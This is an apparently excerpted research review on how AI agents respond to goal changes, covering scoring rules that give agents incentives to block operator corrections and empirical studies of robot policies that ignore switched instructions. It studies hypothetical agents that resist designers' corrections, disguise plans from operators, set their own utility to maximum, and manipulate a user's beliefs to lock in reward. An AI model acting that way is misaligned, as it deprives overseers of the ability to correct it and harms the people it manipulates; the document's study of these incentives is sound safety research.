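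A TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to bad changes as well as good ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows this drawback in agents that can rewrite their own utility functions. Its "ignorant" agent doesn't foresee that a rewrite will change how it acts, so it may damage itself by accident. The "realistic" agent foresees this and judges the future by its present utility function, so it makes only harmless changes to itself, but it also resists designers who want to correct a mistake.

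A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. Suppose a chess program of this kind discovers a command it can type into its text interface to set its utility to 1 whatever happens. Typing the command is its best possible move. With a discount factor of 0.9, the program can then expect a total of 10, the most that any agent in this model can get, without winning another game. The realistic version of the program doesn't use the command, because a future self that scores 1 regardless would win fewer games.

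Economists make a similar distinction between people whose preferences change over time. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that on Monday prefers 30 dollars on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday, but on Tuesday prefers to take the 16. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and tries to constrain its future self, perhaps by leaving that self with less information or fewer resources.

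The cooking robot can behave this way too. Suppose it counts only future rewards, judged by its final goal. Once it has cooked the pizzas, it no longer has a reason to make cooking its goal, and it may switch to washing. A robot that foresees this washes the mud first. Washing earns nothing under the cooking goal it plans to end with, but it removes the later incentive to switch. An operator who saw only the washing might not guess that the robot was protecting its plan to cook.

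Another way to remove the reason for blocking is to score the agent by what the operator wants and treat the input as evidence of what that is. Everitt and colleagues call this "direct learning" in the 2021 paper. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct-learning agent that trusts the user goes to the user's square as soon as it can, to find out what it should collect.

Suppose each step in the machine example counts towards the goal the operator has asked for, even if the agent has kept the request out of its input. Blocking then scores 16 if the operator never asks for B, but 4 if the operator does, because every A part made after step 6 is worthless. The average is 10, well below the 17 and 18 of the two machines. With the faster block and the slower general machine, blocking averages 12, and the specialised machine is best at 17.

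Direct learning gives the agent a reason to seek more information about the operator's wishes, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might do so by forceful interrogation. The agent may also disregard a genuine correction if its designers have given it wrong assumptions about how people express what they want.

### Which moment's preferences should count

Choosing a scoring rule also means deciding whether the operator's latest instruction should override earlier ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, question whether the latest preference should always take priority. They study AI systems that serve a person whose preferences change, sometimes because of what the system does. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Then she tells it to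 forget this and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it is resisting a goal switch, but it is also doing what she first asked.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules, including initial-goal, current-goal (which they call "real-time reward") and final-goal scoring. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but once he has seen them he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates seeing them at +100. Under current-goal scoring, showing them for two steps gives a total of 0, three steps give 100, and each further step adds 100, so the system does best to convert him. Under final-goal scoring, converting him is best even in a one-step episode, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts.

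Initial-goal scoring protects Bob if he starts out with no interest in conspiracies. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". The system has the same incentive to block the input in the machine example, but here it keeps a person's mind from changing.

However, scoring an episode by the initial goal doesn't always favour keeping that goal. Derek, a character adapted from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and remain one, even though by then he rates every step at −10. Changing his goal is therefore the best way to achieve the old one, as it was for Gallow's button-pusher.

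The other rules have flaws too. One scores the system by the preferences the person would have had without it, so the system gets no credit for helping someone grow in ways they otherwise wouldn't have. Another allows only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing. This is safe, but in Bob's case only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight rules either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

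They also doubt that anyone could identify the right rule from the rewards alone. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges. Her rewards are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana, but a formula based only on the rewards must treat them the same way.

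Someone still has to choose a scoring rule even if the goal is part of the state and one fixed reward function covers every case. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule can be written this way once it has been chosen, although some rules require the state to include the whole history. The simplest version, in which the state contains the present goal and the reward depends on it, is current-goal scoring. A programmer who adds the goal to a policy's observations and computes each reward from it has chosen that rule, perhaps without noticing, along with any incentive it gives the agent to influence the goal.

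Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that people partly form their preferences through using technology, so designers should govern how AI systems influence that process rather than look for fixed preferences to satisfy. This would be excessive for a robot arm and a fruit bowl, because the robot usually has no influence on the operator's wish for a banana. Current-goal scoring based on the operator's actual request seems right there. Assistants that talk to the people who instruct them are harder cases, because they can persuade the user not to change the goal and so don't need a blocking device.

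### From the training score to the agent's own values

The calculations above show which plan earns the highest score. They predict a trained agent's behaviour only if the agent has come to care about that score, or acts as if it did. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction". A fixed policy may receive no rewards once training is over. They still expect it to act as if it were maximising its training reward, which is an assumption about how training generalises. The 2021 paper on rocks and diamonds considers only whether the training objective is a good one, not whether the trained system adopts it.

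The learning algorithm can make a difference even when the score is the same. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) describes an earlier result that Q-learning ignores interruptions, while Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, does not.

Training on reward could also give an AI system any of several kinds of motivation. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists three that could each produce behaviour that scores well in training: a desire for reward for its own sake, a collection of habits that depend on context, and an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides the possibilities similarly, into systems that seek to have their behaviour selected, "schemers" that want something they could get through the influence that selection brings, and patchworks of narrower motives that happen to produce high-scoring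 behaviour together.

In the machine example, suppose an agent trained under current-goal scoring with the original costs learns to build the general machine and leave the input alone. It may want a high score, want to give the operator what the operator asks for, or simply have acquired a habit of building general machines. It would behave the same way during training in all three cases.

The three agents act differently when they are deployed where blocking takes 1 step and building the general machine takes 4. The agent that wants a high score blocks the input and scores 18. The agent that wants to meet the operator's requests builds the specialised machine, lets the switch happen and scores 17. The agent with the habit builds another general machine and scores 16. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that nearly identical behaviour in training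 can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the agent's motive.

Because this training included goal switches, an agent that cared only about A parts would have revealed this by blocking the input. But if the goal never changes during training, all four scoring rules give the three plans the same scores of 20, 18 and 16, so the agent learns to build the specialised machine under any of them.

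## Policies trained with one goal per episode

If no training episode contains a goal switch, training doesn't select between agents that would follow a switch and agents that would ignore it. An agent's response to its first switch therefore depends on how its learned behaviour happens to generalise. In experiments, game agents in 2021 took up a new goal with hardly any loss of performance, but robot policies in 2026 nearly always failed to.

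### An early test with game agents

In a 2021 test, Stooke and colleagues changed an agent's goal partway through lengthened episodes in XLand, their 3D game world. They used 500 tasks, each with a single condition to satisfy. The agent had the first goal for 450 steps and the second for 900, the length of an ordinary episode. The other player in the game did nothing.

Only the second goal counted towards the score, and the agents did almost exactly as well as if they had started fresh with it. So a policy can follow a mid-episode goal change even if its training included none.

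The test doesn't show whether the agents would have resisted the change. They had no way to block it, and nothing in their training had suggested that it might come. The researchers also ignored performance in the first third, so the test could not have detected anticipation.

Another limitation is that the goal changed at the same step in every episode, whatever the agent was doing. Some agents may have been carrying an object to its destination, while others may have finished the first job long before. In the robot experiments, what the agent was doing when the goal changed made a large difference.

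### Combinations that training never checks

A goal-conditioned policy produces an action for every combination of state and goal, but it is trained only on the combinations that come up. Suppose a robot arm practises with one instruction per episode and always goes straight to the right fruit. Its hand is then never just above the apple while the instruction is "banana". If an operator switches the goal from apple to banana at that point, the policy will still produce an action, but it may be a poor one because the policy was never trained on that combination.

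More data of the same kind may not help. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which some recorded journeys go from state 2 to state 3 and others from state 3 to state 4, but none goes from 2 to 4. Even with unlimited recordings like these, a policy that learns by copying the actions that led to each goal is not guaranteed to act correctly in state 2 when its goal is state 4.

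They tested two methods of this kind in simulated mazes, pairing positions with goals that appeared in the data separately but never together. Both methods performed poorly on these pairs. Ten times as much data barely improved one of them, and adding layers to its network had no effect.

*Bootstrapping*, which trains a value estimate on the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state, can fill the gap. State 3 gets a high value for the goal because it leads to state 4, and state 2 then gets one because it leads to state 3, even though no single journey included both steps.

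Ghugare and colleagues also improved results by a factor of up to 2.5 by linking separate recordings. When one recorded journey passed close to another, they relabelled the first with a goal from later in the second. Hindsight relabelling usually can't link journeys this way, because it takes the substitute goal from the same recording.

### Why imitation can't detect an ignored instruction

Li and colleagues prove a stronger result for robots that learn by copying demonstrations. When the robot's situation reveals which task it is doing, a policy that ignores the instruction can score exactly as well in training as one that follows it.

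Let s be everything the policy observes apart from its instruction, including the camera images and the arm's recent motion. Let g be the instruction and a the action in the demonstration. Training looks for the policy with the lowest average loss,

J(π) = E[ ℓ(π(· | s, g), a) ],

where ℓ measures how badly the policy's output matches the demonstrated action. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Call a state *committed* if every demonstration that passes through it has the same instruction, and write c(s) for that instruction. A hand just above the apple is an example, with c(s) = "apple".
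2. In a committed state, s already determines g. The instruction therefore adds no information about which action the demonstrator will take.
3. Take any policy π and construct a second policy π′ that ignores the instruction in committed states. There it does what π would do under the usual instruction, so π′(a | s, g) = π(a | s, c(s)). In all other states it is the same as π.
4. Compare their losses. The policies can differ only in a committed state with an instruction other than c(s), and the demonstrations contain no such case. So J(π′) = J(π).
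5. Now switch the instruction in a committed state. The output of π′ doesn't change at all, so it ignores the switch completely.

Suppose there are 100 demonstrations of an arm fetching the apple and 100 of it fetching the banana, all from the same starting position. The arm moves left for the apple and right for the banana. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the policy gives to the demonstrated action. At the start, a policy that follows the instruction can reach a loss of 0, while one that ignores it can do no better than ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours following the instruction there. But halfway to the apple, all 100 demonstrations have the instruction "apple" and continue towards the apple, so both policies can reach a loss of 0.

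Adding ten demonstrations in which the instruction changes to "banana" halfway through and the arm turns back would break this tie, whereas adding another million of the same kind as before would not. A policy that ignored the instruction could then give turning back a probability of only 1 in 11, and its average loss at that point would be about 0.30, while a policy that followed the instruction could still reach 0.

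The proof doesn't show that training will produce π′. Li and colleagues expect it to, because deep networks tend to rely on the simplest cue that is good enough. They also assume a sharp boundary between committed and other states, but real demonstrations overlap, which makes the boundary more gradual.

Similar shortcuts were a known problem in imitation learning. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine found in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse, because the training procedure doesn't account for what caused the expert's actions. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a driving policy that observes its own speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped, which researchers call the "inertia problem".

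### When robots stop following new instructions

Li and colleagues tested their prediction in LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. One black bowl stands on a stove and an identical one on a wooden cabinet. At the start, the two tasks differ only in the instruction, which tells the robot which bowl to put on a plate. When the instruction stayed the same throughout, π0.5, a publicly released policy from the company Physical Intelligence, completed the task in all 120 runs.

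The researchers then switched the instruction from one bowl to the other at different steps. π0.5 followed the new instruction in 40 of 40 trials at step 0, 39 of 40 at step 5, 18 of 40 at step 10 and 2 of 40 at step 15. It followed none of the 520 switches from step 20 onwards. The gripper typically closes on a bowl around steps 37 to 51, so the policy already failed to follow most switches made some 30 to 40 steps before the grasp.

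The main test had 160 trials, each with one task switch between steps 12 and 42. π0.5 followed the switch in two trials (1.2%), completed the old task in 71.9% and completed neither task in 26.9%. An earlier policy from the same company, π0, followed none of the switches.

The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the robot's task from image features that the policy's network computed with an empty instruction. The two tasks were indistinguishable at step 0, but by step 10 the classifier was right every time for π0.5. The policy's responsiveness also fell sharply by step 10, which fits the proof. The researchers measured responsiveness as the share of the redirection needed for the new task that appeared in the policy's planned movements, where 1 would be a full redirection. It fell from 0.93 at the start to 0.42 at step 10 and 0.01 at step 20.

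The network's attention to the instruction, the weight it gives those words when computing an action, stayed between 0.92 and 1.20 times its initial level. So the instruction still reached the part of the network that produces movements, but had almost no effect there. Artificially increasing the attention raised the success rate to at most 5%.

A policy can therefore do very well on ordinary benchmarks while ignoring its instruction for most of each episode. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the usual success rate along with how it falls when the instruction is switched later in the episode. They also warn that other inputs, including user preferences and safety constraints, could lose their influence in the same way if they become redundant once the robot is moving.

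### Four possible outcomes after a switch

Yardımcı (2026), in *Heed*, found the same problem in GR00T N1.7, a robot policy from NVIDIA. The test used 12 ordered pairs of tasks from a single LIBERO scene, and each new instruction named a task that the robot could do there. The test recorded whether, after the switch, the robot completed only the new task, only the old one, the old one followed by the new one, or neither. These categories are more informative than a success rate, which would count a robot that finished the old task and one that stopped moving as the same failure.

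Half the switches came at 0.4 of the first task's median completion time and half at 0.7. In control runs without a switch, the first task was still unfinished at both points in every episode. GR00T N1.7 completed the new task in 96 of 2,160 episodes, or 4.4%, and π0.5 did so in 18. Each column below covers 1,080 episodes.

| Outcome | GR00T N1.7, switch at 0.4 | GR00T N1.7, switch at 0.7 | π0.5, switch at 0.4 | π0.5, switch at 0.7 |
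|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Completed the new task | 60 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Completed only the old task | 541 | 786 | 288 | 343 |
| Completed neither | 479 | 258 | 783 | 728 |

GR00T N1.7 did the new task in 96 episodes, 60 after early switches and 36 after late ones. In 44 of them (20 early and 24 late), it had already finished the old task. It abandoned the old task for the new one in only the other 52. Counting all 96 as ordinary compliance would make the policy look nearly twice as responsive as it was.

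Lack of skill doesn't explain these results. When the instruction didn't change during an episode, GR00T N1.7 solved 81 of 100 episodes in one run and 82 of 100 in another, and π0.5 solved 561 of 630.

Yardımcı also tested a wider range of switch times for GR00T N1.7, with 360 episodes at each. When the switch came at 0.1 of the median completion time, the robot completed only the new task in 123 episodes and only the old one in 57. At 0.25, the counts were 15 and 143, and at 0.85 they were 0 and 322. Most of the loss in new-task completions therefore comes early, as it did in the two-bowl scene.

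A small trial with a simulated humanoid had a similar result. A third of the way through the time allowed, the robot's instruction changed from closing a fridge door to opening a cabinet door. In eight of the ten episodes, the robot did only the old task, and in the other two it did neither.

### Inertia or goal protection?

The experiments can test whether a robot acquired a lasting goal from its first instruction and kept pursuing it after the input changed. The evidence mostly suggests that the robots did not. Even a robot that carried on with its old task would not be evidence of goal protection, which predicts effort to stop the input from changing, because these robots had no way to do that.

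Whether π0.5 followed a mid-episode switch depended on what the new instruction changed. In a LIBERO kitchen scene, Li and colleagues either named a different object or gave the same bowl a new destination. At step 40, π0.5 followed only 7 of 48 switches to a different object but every change of destination. It followed 14 of 16 destination changes at step 60, and success collapsed at step 80, when the arm was already carrying the bowl to the old destination.

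Inertia explains better than a lasting goal why the policy responds differently to a change of object and a change of destination. An arm's approach reveals which object it will pick up, but not yet where it will take it, so the policy still needs the instruction to determine the destination. A robot with a lasting goal of putting the bowl on the stove should resist an instruction to put it on a plate instead, since that would defeat the goal.

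Moving the arm also restored π0.5's response to the instruction. In the two-bowl scene, a scripted controller opened the gripper and returned the arm to its initial pose, then let the policy continue under the new instruction. The policy now succeeded in 90.0% of trials and never went back to complete the old task. If it had a lasting goal of fetching the first bowl, that goal should have persisted after the arm was moved.

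The researchers had similar success moving the arm forwards with their Wormhole method, which carries the arm part of the way to the new object and then returns control to the policy. It succeeded in 93.1% of the trials. This shows that the robot's position influenced its behaviour more than the goal it started with. It doesn't show that the policy was following its instruction again, because being near the new bowl may be enough to make the policy fetch it.

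In Yardımcı's test, π0.5 completed neither the old task nor the new one in 70% of the episodes. A robot that still had the old goal, and enough skill to achieve it, should usually have completed the old task.

Results from *DeRail* also suggest habit. A robot partway to a bowl lifted it in all 20 trials despite an instruction to remain still, but in none when it started 5 centimetres above its usual position.

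These results don't rule out every kind of goal protection. No robot had a blocking device that it understood, and a robot could conceivably have both inertia and an incentive to resist. But inertia explains where the robots succeeded as well as where they failed, and it requires only that they learned by imitation to link situations with actions.

Inertia can still be dangerous. If an operator tells a robot arm to stop because someone's hand is in the way, and the arm keeps moving, it can injure that person whether or not it has a goal.

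### Training on demonstrations with switches

If the problem is missing data, adding switches to the demonstrations should help, even though the training gives no reward for accepting them. Li and colleagues tested this by generating switch data automatically. At the switch, a script used the simulator's record of the new bowl's grasp point to move the arm to 15 centimetres above it. The original π0.5 then completed the task. They kept 596 successful episodes, 477 of which contained a switch.

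Ordinary imitation learning on this data raised the success rate for goal switches in committed states from 1.2% to 87.5%. Rotating and cropping the training images raised it to 88.8%. The policy needed no script to move its arm during the test.

The researchers also built a version with an added component that learned to point to the object named in the instruction. The instruction could affect the robot's movements only through this pointer. Trained on a revised set of 589 episodes, this version followed 92.1% of the switches over three training runs, compared with 85.2% for ordinary imitation of the same data. When the researchers hid the pointer from the part of the network that produces movements, success in the two runs they checked fell from 91–96% to 5–20%. This version therefore depended on the instruction, which the original policy had ignored.

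Some of the gap between the two versions arose because the revised data made ordinary imitation worse. The pointer also didn't help π0, which followed 55.9% of switches with it and 62.5% without it. The evidence for adding switches to the data is therefore stronger than for the pointer. All of these tests used the same two bowls in simulation.

Most of the remaining failures had a mechanical cause. While reaching for the far bowl for the old task, the arm sometimes straightened its elbow to the limit of the joint, and no controller the researchers tried could bring it back in time. The pointer still selected the new bowl in these trials.

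### Why the game agents may have been different

No experiment has established why the XLand agents followed their new goals while the robot policies did not. One hypothesis is that reinforcement learning on varied tasks kept the goal input useful throughout the episode, so the agents never learned to ignore it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically break the tie in Li and colleagues' proof. An arm that has already learned to go straight to the banana is never halfway to the apple with "banana" in its input, so ignoring the instruction there wouldn't reduce its reward. But while it is still learning, it will sometimes end up near the apple by mistake when it should be fetching the banana, and it will get more reward if it turns round. A policy that only copies successful demonstrations lacks this experience.

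Varied tasks could have a similar effect. XLand generated many worlds and goals, so an agent holding a purple sphere might have the goal of holding it, taking it to a yellow sphere or putting it on a particular floor. The agent would often be unable to tell which from its situation, so it would have to keep using its goal input.

Some XLand goals could also be met in more than one way. In one episode, an agent could score by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. It first prepared to take the pyramid to the floor, then saw the sphere and took the pyramid there instead. The goal input hadn't changed, but the agent had practised switching plans mid-episode.

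Research on unfamiliar combinations of states and goals partially supports this hypothesis. In one experiment in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025), agents practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid, then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter in the test. An agent that learned by bootstrapping was almost perfect with one box but failed every test with four. Some failures occurred because the agent moved a box towards the final quarter too early, creating an arrangement it had never seen in training.

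In another experiment, the agents had seen every state before, but not paired with the goal they were given. Most did well, including some that learned without bootstrapping, and those with larger networks did better. So bootstrapping is not always necessary or sufficient for following an unfamiliar combination of state and goal. These agents kept one goal throughout each episode, but their results suggest that an agent will find it harder to follow a switch if pursuing the old goal has taken it into an unfamiliar state.

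The XLand agents may also have needed to generalise less than it seems. Ghugare and colleagues examined a popular set of maze data and found that most of the supposedly new combinations of position and goal were already in the training data. Similarly, varied practice in XLand could have covered many of the combinations in the goal-change test, even though no training episode contained a goal change.

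Imitation doesn't always lead to inertia either. *RACER* (2024) describes an imitation-trained robot policy designed to recover from failures. In one test, a user changes the robot's goal mid-task, for example by asking it to use a different jar when it is about to release a lid onto the original one. The policy completed the new task in 60 of 100 trials across four tasks. Its failure-recovery training may have helped by including more situations in which the usual next movement was wrong, but the test doesn't establish this.

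Two experiments could help separate the effects of reinforcement learning and varied tasks. In the first, researchers would record a game agent's successful episodes, each with a single goal, and train a second policy to copy them. This copy would learn from the same varied tasks but without making its own mistakes. In the second, researchers would train a robot arm from scratch with reinforcement learning in the two-bowl scene, with one goal per episode. The arm would make plenty of mistakes, but its tasks would vary little. Researchers would then switch both agents' goals at several points on the way to an object.

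| What makes an agent follow switches | Copy of the game agent | Arm in the two-bowl scene |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Ignores the switch | Follows the switch |
| Varied tasks | Follows the switch | Ignores the switch |
| Either is enough | Follows the switch | Follows the switch |
| Both are necessary | Ignores the switch | Ignores the switch |

Yardımcı plans a related comparison in which some robots get further training by reinforcement learning with a fixed instruction and others with instructions that change. The robots will already have learned by imitation, so if the fixed-instruction group still ignores changes of instruction, the earlier training could be the cause.

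Inertia may arise because the state reveals the goal. To test this, researchers could train a classifier to guess the game agent's goal from its state, as Li and colleagues did for the robots. If the explanation is right, the agent should respond worst to goal switches when the classifier is most accurate. If it responds equally well at every switch, something else must be causing the inertia.

A test for resistance would still need a button that lets the agent block a goal change. An agent trained with one goal per episode has never lost reward because its goal changed, so it has had no chance to learn that pressing the button increases its reward. If it pressed the button anyway, but only while the button worked, that would be much better evidence of goal protection than an arm that keeps moving towards the wrong bowl after the goal changes.

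## Adding goal changes to robot demonstrations

A robot that learns by copying can learn to follow goal switches if its training data contain them. Li and colleagues achieved a 92.1% success rate this way. But such data are hard to collect. One team recorded 200 demonstrations by remote control to cover the switch from one particular task to another. At that rate, the 90 ordered pairs of ten tasks would need 18,000 demonstrations. Researchers have therefore tried to make switch data from ordinary demonstrations or from the policy's own runs.

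### Playing a demonstration backwards

*SwitchVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the paper for which the 200 demonstrations were recorded, also describes a method that doesn't need them. The method takes a recording of one task and works out what the arm should do at each step if the instruction changed to a different task, which depends on whether the gripper is touching an object. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled contact from wrist-camera pictures, and the researchers refined its labels using how far the gripper was open. When people checked the labels, about 81% were right.

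Each recorded step can then teach one of three behaviours:

- *Forward*: the instruction matches the recording, and the policy learns to copy the actions that came next.
- *Rollback*: the instruction doesn't match and the gripper is touching something. The policy learns to produce the preceding actions in reverse order.
- *Advance*: the instruction doesn't match and the gripper is touching nothing. The policy learns to move to the average starting pose of the new task.

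The policy also receives the previous instruction as input. If the robot is holding a cookie box when the user asks for the lemon, it should put the box back, move to the lemon task's starting pose and begin.

The researchers tested goal switches before contact (early), during contact (mid) and after the first task's action (late). The table shows success rates in percent and, for comparison, includes two policies trained without switches.

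| Setting and policy | No switch | Early | Mid | Late |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulation, π0 | 92.3 | 40.7 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0 | 40.6 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| Simulation, SwitchVLA | 93.0 | 93.5 | 50.9 | 68.7 |
| First physical robot, π0 | 97.9 | 50.1 | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| First physical robot, SwitchVLA | 95.9 | 99.3 | 95.1 | 75.0 |
| Second physical robot, π0 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
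| Second physical robot, SwitchVLA | 100.0 | 95.1 | 96.5 | 94.4 |

The scoring favours SwitchVLA somewhat. A switch counted as a success only if the robot dealt with the old task in the intended way before completing the new one, so a robot that dropped the cookie box and then fetched the lemon would fail. This rule may explain some of the zero scores.

The 200 remote-controlled demonstrations allow a fairer comparison. When the researchers added them to the training data of a plain version of the network, its success on mid-contact switches for that pair of tasks rose from 0% to 91.7%. SwitchVLA reached 100% without them. So a policy doesn't need a special design to follow a switch, and the main advantage of the labelling scheme is that the training data takes less work to collect.

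Playing actions backwards undoes only some of them. It will return a box to a table, for example, but won't put poured water back in a jug. Some actions are also dangerous to interrupt. *CIRRA* (2026), a system for household robots, distinguishes subtasks that the robot can stop immediately, those it can stop at the next safe point, and those it must finish, because a badly timed interruption can make it drop what it is holding. A short delay after a goal change may therefore be the robot waiting until it can stop safely, rather than inertia.

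### Finding where the instruction has no effect

In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a policy *steerable* at a state if it can complete a new task when the instruction changes there. They measure this by starting the robot on one task, changing the instruction to each of the other tasks at sampled steps, and repeating every combination ten times. The steerability score is the average success rate. In LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks in one scene, π0.5 scored 0.40 and OpenVLA-OFT 0.25, although both complete over 90% of the tasks when the instruction stays the same.

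Because this takes thousands of runs, Chen and colleagues also use a cheaper estimate, the *conditional mutual information* between the action A and the instruction L in state s:

I(A; L | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | s, L).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula measures how much knowing the instruction reduces uncertainty about the robot's next action. If the instructions "apple" and "banana" are equally likely, the result is ln 2 (about 0.69) when the arm always goes left for one and right for the other, and 0 when it always goes left for both.

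A switch can't succeed if the mutual information between instruction and action is too low. For two equally likely instructions, the mutual information is at least ½D², where D is the largest difference the instruction makes to the policy's probability of choosing any set of actions. If a switch needs a D of at least 0.5 to succeed, it can't succeed where the mutual information is below 0.125. High mutual information doesn't guarantee success, because the two instructions may produce two different wrong movements. Across several models and training methods, estimated mutual information had a correlation of 0.74 with measured steerability.

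Chen and colleagues use the estimate to decide where to generate switch data:

1. They pick a state from a run of the old task where the instruction has little effect.
2. They find the closest suitable state in a demonstration of the new task. Both states must belong to the same stage, such as before the grasp or while carrying an object.
3. They move the arm between the two states and let the robot carry on with the new task.
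4. They train the policy on the successful results.

In a further stage, self-refining behavioural cloning, the policy attempts more switches and trains on its own successes. In simulation, the whole method raised π0.5's steerability by about ten percentage points, which would still leave around half of the switches failing. On a physical robot in a kitchen scene, the policy succeeded at 73% of switches after training on the generated data alone, compared with 33% after fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations and 7% before any fine-tuning. The ordinary demonstrations had raised success without switches to 90%, so doing each task well was not enough to switch between them reliably.

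Changing only the labels takes even less work. *CAST* (2025) adds instructions that the robot could have received but didn't, and this made policies more responsive to language. Chen and colleagues paired such instructions with the first few actions of their generated movements, which improved steerability, but less than complete switch trajectories did.

Careless relabelling can make a policy less sensitive to its goal input. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that this happened when researchers replaced some training goals with random ones. A random goal gives no information about the recorded action, so the policy learns to rely less on its goal input.

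### Steering away from competing tasks

Later switches are harder to follow. The LIBERO-Goal-Switch test from *DeRail* covers all 90 ordered pairs of the ten tasks. π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0% of episodes when the switch came at step 10, but in 34.4% when it came at step 25. Even with the later switch, it did far better than in the two-bowl scene, probably in part because some of the pairs change only an object's destination, which π0.5 handles better.

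In a second test, CALVIN-Custom-Switch, the researchers placed the arm partway along the path to one object or button and gave it only the instruction for another. When the starting pose corresponded to steps 15–21 of a 30-step approach, π0.5 succeeded in 5.8% of episodes. It never received an instruction for the first target, so it can't have been protecting that goal. These failures are stronger evidence for inertia than failures after a real switch, where the policy did have an earlier goal.

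In many of these states the new instruction still has a small effect on the arm's movement. The researchers' correction amplifies it:

a_final = a_new + λ Σₕ (1/dₕ)(a_new − aₕ).

Here a_new is the action the policy chooses under the new instruction, and aₕ is the action it would choose in the same state under a competing instruction h. The sum covers tasks whose demonstrated paths pass close to the gripper, and dₕ is the gripper's average distance from the nearest points on those paths. The constant λ sets the overall strength.

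Suppose λ is 0.03 and the gripper is 0.06 metres from the demonstrated paths to the apple, which gives a weight of 0.5. The policy would move the arm 10 millimetres left for "apple" and 2 millimetres left for "banana", so the "banana" movement ends 8 millimetres further right. The correction adds half of that difference, 4 millimetres, to the "banana" movement, and the arm moves 2 millimetres right.

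The correction needs no training. It raised π0.5's success from 5.8% to 54.6% for steps 15–21 of the CALVIN test, and from 0.8% to 14.2% for steps 21–27. On a physical arm switching between a red and a blue block, it raised π0's successes from 22 to 52 out of 80 trials.

If the policy would make the same movement under both instructions, the difference is zero and the formula has no effect. Moving the arm may then work better. *Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a policy's internal activations so that it returns the arm to a pose from which it can start the new task.

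*DeRail* also used the successful corrected runs as training data. It discarded everything before the switch in each run, fine-tuned the policy on the rest and tested it with the correction turned off. The table, again in percent, compares this policy with one trained on the same number of successful uncorrected runs.

| π0.5, time of switch | Original policy | Trained on uncorrected runs | Trained on corrected runs |
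|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LIBERO, step 25 (as in training) | 34.4 | 48.9 | 52.2 |
| LIBERO, step 30 (later than in training) | 27.8 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| CALVIN, steps 9–15 (as in training) | 23.3 | 32.5 | 57.1 |
| CALVIN, steps 15–21 (later than in training) | 5.8 | 8.3 | 23.8 |

The policy therefore learned something that carried over to later switches. Success at step 60 rose from 17.8% originally to 28.9% after one round and 37.8% after a second, which used new runs that switched at step 40.

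However, training on an instruction doesn't ensure that a robot will follow it mid-task. The researchers trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 demonstrations of the instruction "remain still", starting from poses across the workspace, then gave it that instruction partway through other tasks. After 100 more steps, the gripper was at least 10 centimetres from where it should have stopped in all 50 runs, and 23 centimetres away on average. The training may have failed because the arm was still throughout every demonstration, so none showed it stopping mid-task.

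### What copying demonstrators can teach

Imitation training doesn't reward a policy for blocking a goal switch. A policy minimizes the loss −ln π(a | s, g) by choosing each action with the same probability as the demonstrators. Suppose a button blocks new instructions, and the demonstrators never press it. Any probability the policy gives to pressing the button is taken from the actions they did choose, which increases the loss. This is true even if pressing it would let the arm deliver more apples, because the loss doesn't depend on the number of apples delivered.

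The policy also learns from the demonstrators whether to prepare for a switch. If they go straight for the apple until the instruction changes, the policy learns to do that too, even if a path between the two fruits would save time on average. Adding switches to the data can therefore reduce inertia without creating the incentives that a reward for the whole episode can create. But if the demonstrations never include a blocking button, the loss doesn't determine what the policy will do when it encounters one.

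The argument also assumes that the demonstrators don't hedge. Suppose they know that "apple" often changes to "banana", and in 60 of 100 demonstrations they steer between the fruits until they are sure. The policy with the lowest loss will then take the middle path 60% of the time. It has learned anticipation without any reward, because it acts differently before a switch as a result of the demonstrators expecting one. It would keep hedging at the same rate in a kitchen where nobody ever changed their mind, unless its input indicated that switches are rare there. If the demonstrators rushed to grab the apple or pressed the button, the policy would learn those habits in the same way.

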